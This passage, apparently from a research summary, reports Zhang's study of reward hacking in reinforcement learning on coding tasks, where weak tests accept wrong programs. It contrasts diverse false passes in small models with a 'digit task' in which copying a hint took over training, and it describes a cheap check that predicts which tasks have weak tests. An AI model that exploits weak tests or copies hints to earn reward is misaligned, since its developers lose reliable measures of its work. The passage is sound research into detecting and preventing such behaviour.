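False passes were as frequent in the first training steps as they were later, and the untrained models wrote the same wrong outputs. This resembles the idealised result, in which training selects mistakes the base policy already makes and keeps them in proportion, more than it resembles the takeover in the digit task. In the largest group of false passes, all 55 wrong programs were different and none showed signs of cheating. No single mistake was common enough to become dominant, and a bug that passed on one task was probably of little use on another, whereas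 copying the hint in the digit task worked everywhere.

Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce false passes. Before training, Zhang used 16 samples per task from the base model to estimate which tasks had tests that accepted wrong programs. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false-pass reward that each task later gave. A developer with a stronger set of tests for comparison can run this check with little compute and repair the worst tasks before training.

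Zhang found no growth in false passes over 400 training steps in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, or in a planned continuation to 800 steps. Zhang makes no claim about larger models, which may be better at finding a trick that works across many tasks.
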